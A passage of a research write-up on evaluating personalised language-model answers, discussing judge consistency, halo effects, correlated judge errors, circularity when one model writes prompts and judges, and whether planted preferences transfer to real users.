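A judge that is equally generous to both answers causes no error here, but one that exaggerates or misses differences in style changes the result. The developers therefore compared candidate judges by having each one score how far an answer followed a principle and, separately, how far it avoided that principle. A consistent judge's two scores should add up to about 11 and move in opposite directions. They chose gpt-oss-120b because it did well on both measures and ran quickly. This check shows that the judge is consistent, but a consistent judge could still score the wrong quality as "gentle". Detecting that would require human ratings of the same answers.

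Scores for separate qualities can also show a halo effect, where a general impression of the text affects each score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this in twelve language models that graded essays, by calculating the correlation that remained between trait scores after accounting for the essay's overall quality. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. For trained human raters, it was almost zero on one set of essays and about the same as the models' average on another. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) warns of a related weakness in people's ratings, where a rating for a named attribute can reward something the label doesn't cover, such as length.

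These errors cancel like any others if the system ignores the user, but they may not if it personalises its answers. If gentle answers also tend to get high scores for being casual, a system that wrongly writes gently for a user who wants casual answers will get some undeserved credit.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without written reasoning. When Jev was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, against the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. The judges erred alike whether they read the whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time, which researchers recommend to avoid halo effects. Replacing gpt-oss-120b with another judge might therefore leave many of its errors in place.

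### One model as writer and judge

gpt-oss-120b wrote the users' prompts and also judged the answers. The theorem covers this overlap for a system that ignores the user. It requires C to be independent of the prompts and answers, but it doesn't require the writer and the judge to be different models. Whatever gpt-oss-120b likes about replies to its own prompts, the random signs turn it into a penalty as often as a reward.

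The theorem doesn't cover the size of routing's gain, which the overlap could affect in two ways. First, the traits may be much easier to recognise in these prompts than in real people's writing. The phrase "nervous about" was more than 6,000 times as common in anxious users' prompts as in prompts written for other traits, and the tech-savvy users' prompts often contained the words "tech savvy". Although APM hides which preference goes with a trait, it does little to hide the trait itself, so a classifier could do well by learning such stock phrases.

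Second, the judge that graded the final answers also supplied the scores used to label the training users. Routing therefore learned which styles this judge would reward, which makes the evaluation partly circular. The default labels limit this effect because they record only which of ten principles matters and in which direction. But when the developers trained the classifier to predict the judge's full scores instead, the ratio rose from 1.79 to 1.90. They attribute the improvement to richer information about the users. That is plausible, but some of it could come from learning how this judge tends to score. Grading the same answers with an unrelated judge would help separate the two explanations.

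### Arbitrary preferences and real ones

A high score on APM shows that a method learned an arbitrary rule from feedback and applied it to new users, not that real people would like its answers. Under some mappings, the highest-scoring reply to an anxious user avoids being gentle, which few anxious people would want.

The randomness also removes connections that a good assistant ought to use. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked language models separately for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users, and they report that a user's topics and writing style help to predict that user's ranking. The individual rankings are noisy because the users averaged only 59 different prompts each and the ratings covered 20 models. But if the connection is real, a model that has already learned it has an advantage with real users but not on APM.

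Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026) instead based the links in *VIBE-Bench* on psychological research. In one task, a model has to infer someone's personality from chats about their work and hobbies, then choose a way of coping with distress that suits it. They found that current personalisation methods mostly relied on surface similarity between the history and the question, and didn't learn the link between personality and coping. These links are more realistic than APM's, but they describe averages over many people. A system could score well by applying a stereotype that is wrong for the person asking, which APM's random links prevent.

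As with PersonalLLM, success with constructed preferences may not carry over to real ones. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* tested a method that learns one direction of preference for the whole population and an adjustment for each user. On simulated users with planted preferences, the users' own directions predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for a single shared direction. On Community Alignment, a large collection of real people's choices, removing the individual adjustments made no measurable difference, and on PRISM the adjustments gave no reliable benefit. The method did recover preferences planted in PRISM's data, so it was able to detect at least some individual preferences there. Real preferences may be weaker than the planted ones, or take a form that the method can't represent.

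Swapping real users' records, as He and colleagues did with their annotators' examples, tests for personal fit without inventing preferences. *Less Is Personal* (2026) replaced records in a user's profile with other people's records that had similar content and were about equally relevant to the question. People who didn't know which profile had produced which output separately judged its faithfulness to the task, its match with the user's style and their overall preference. Two people's records never match perfectly, so this control has no equivalent of APM's exact zero. The study therefore also checked whether the matching procedure alone could create an apparent personal effect.
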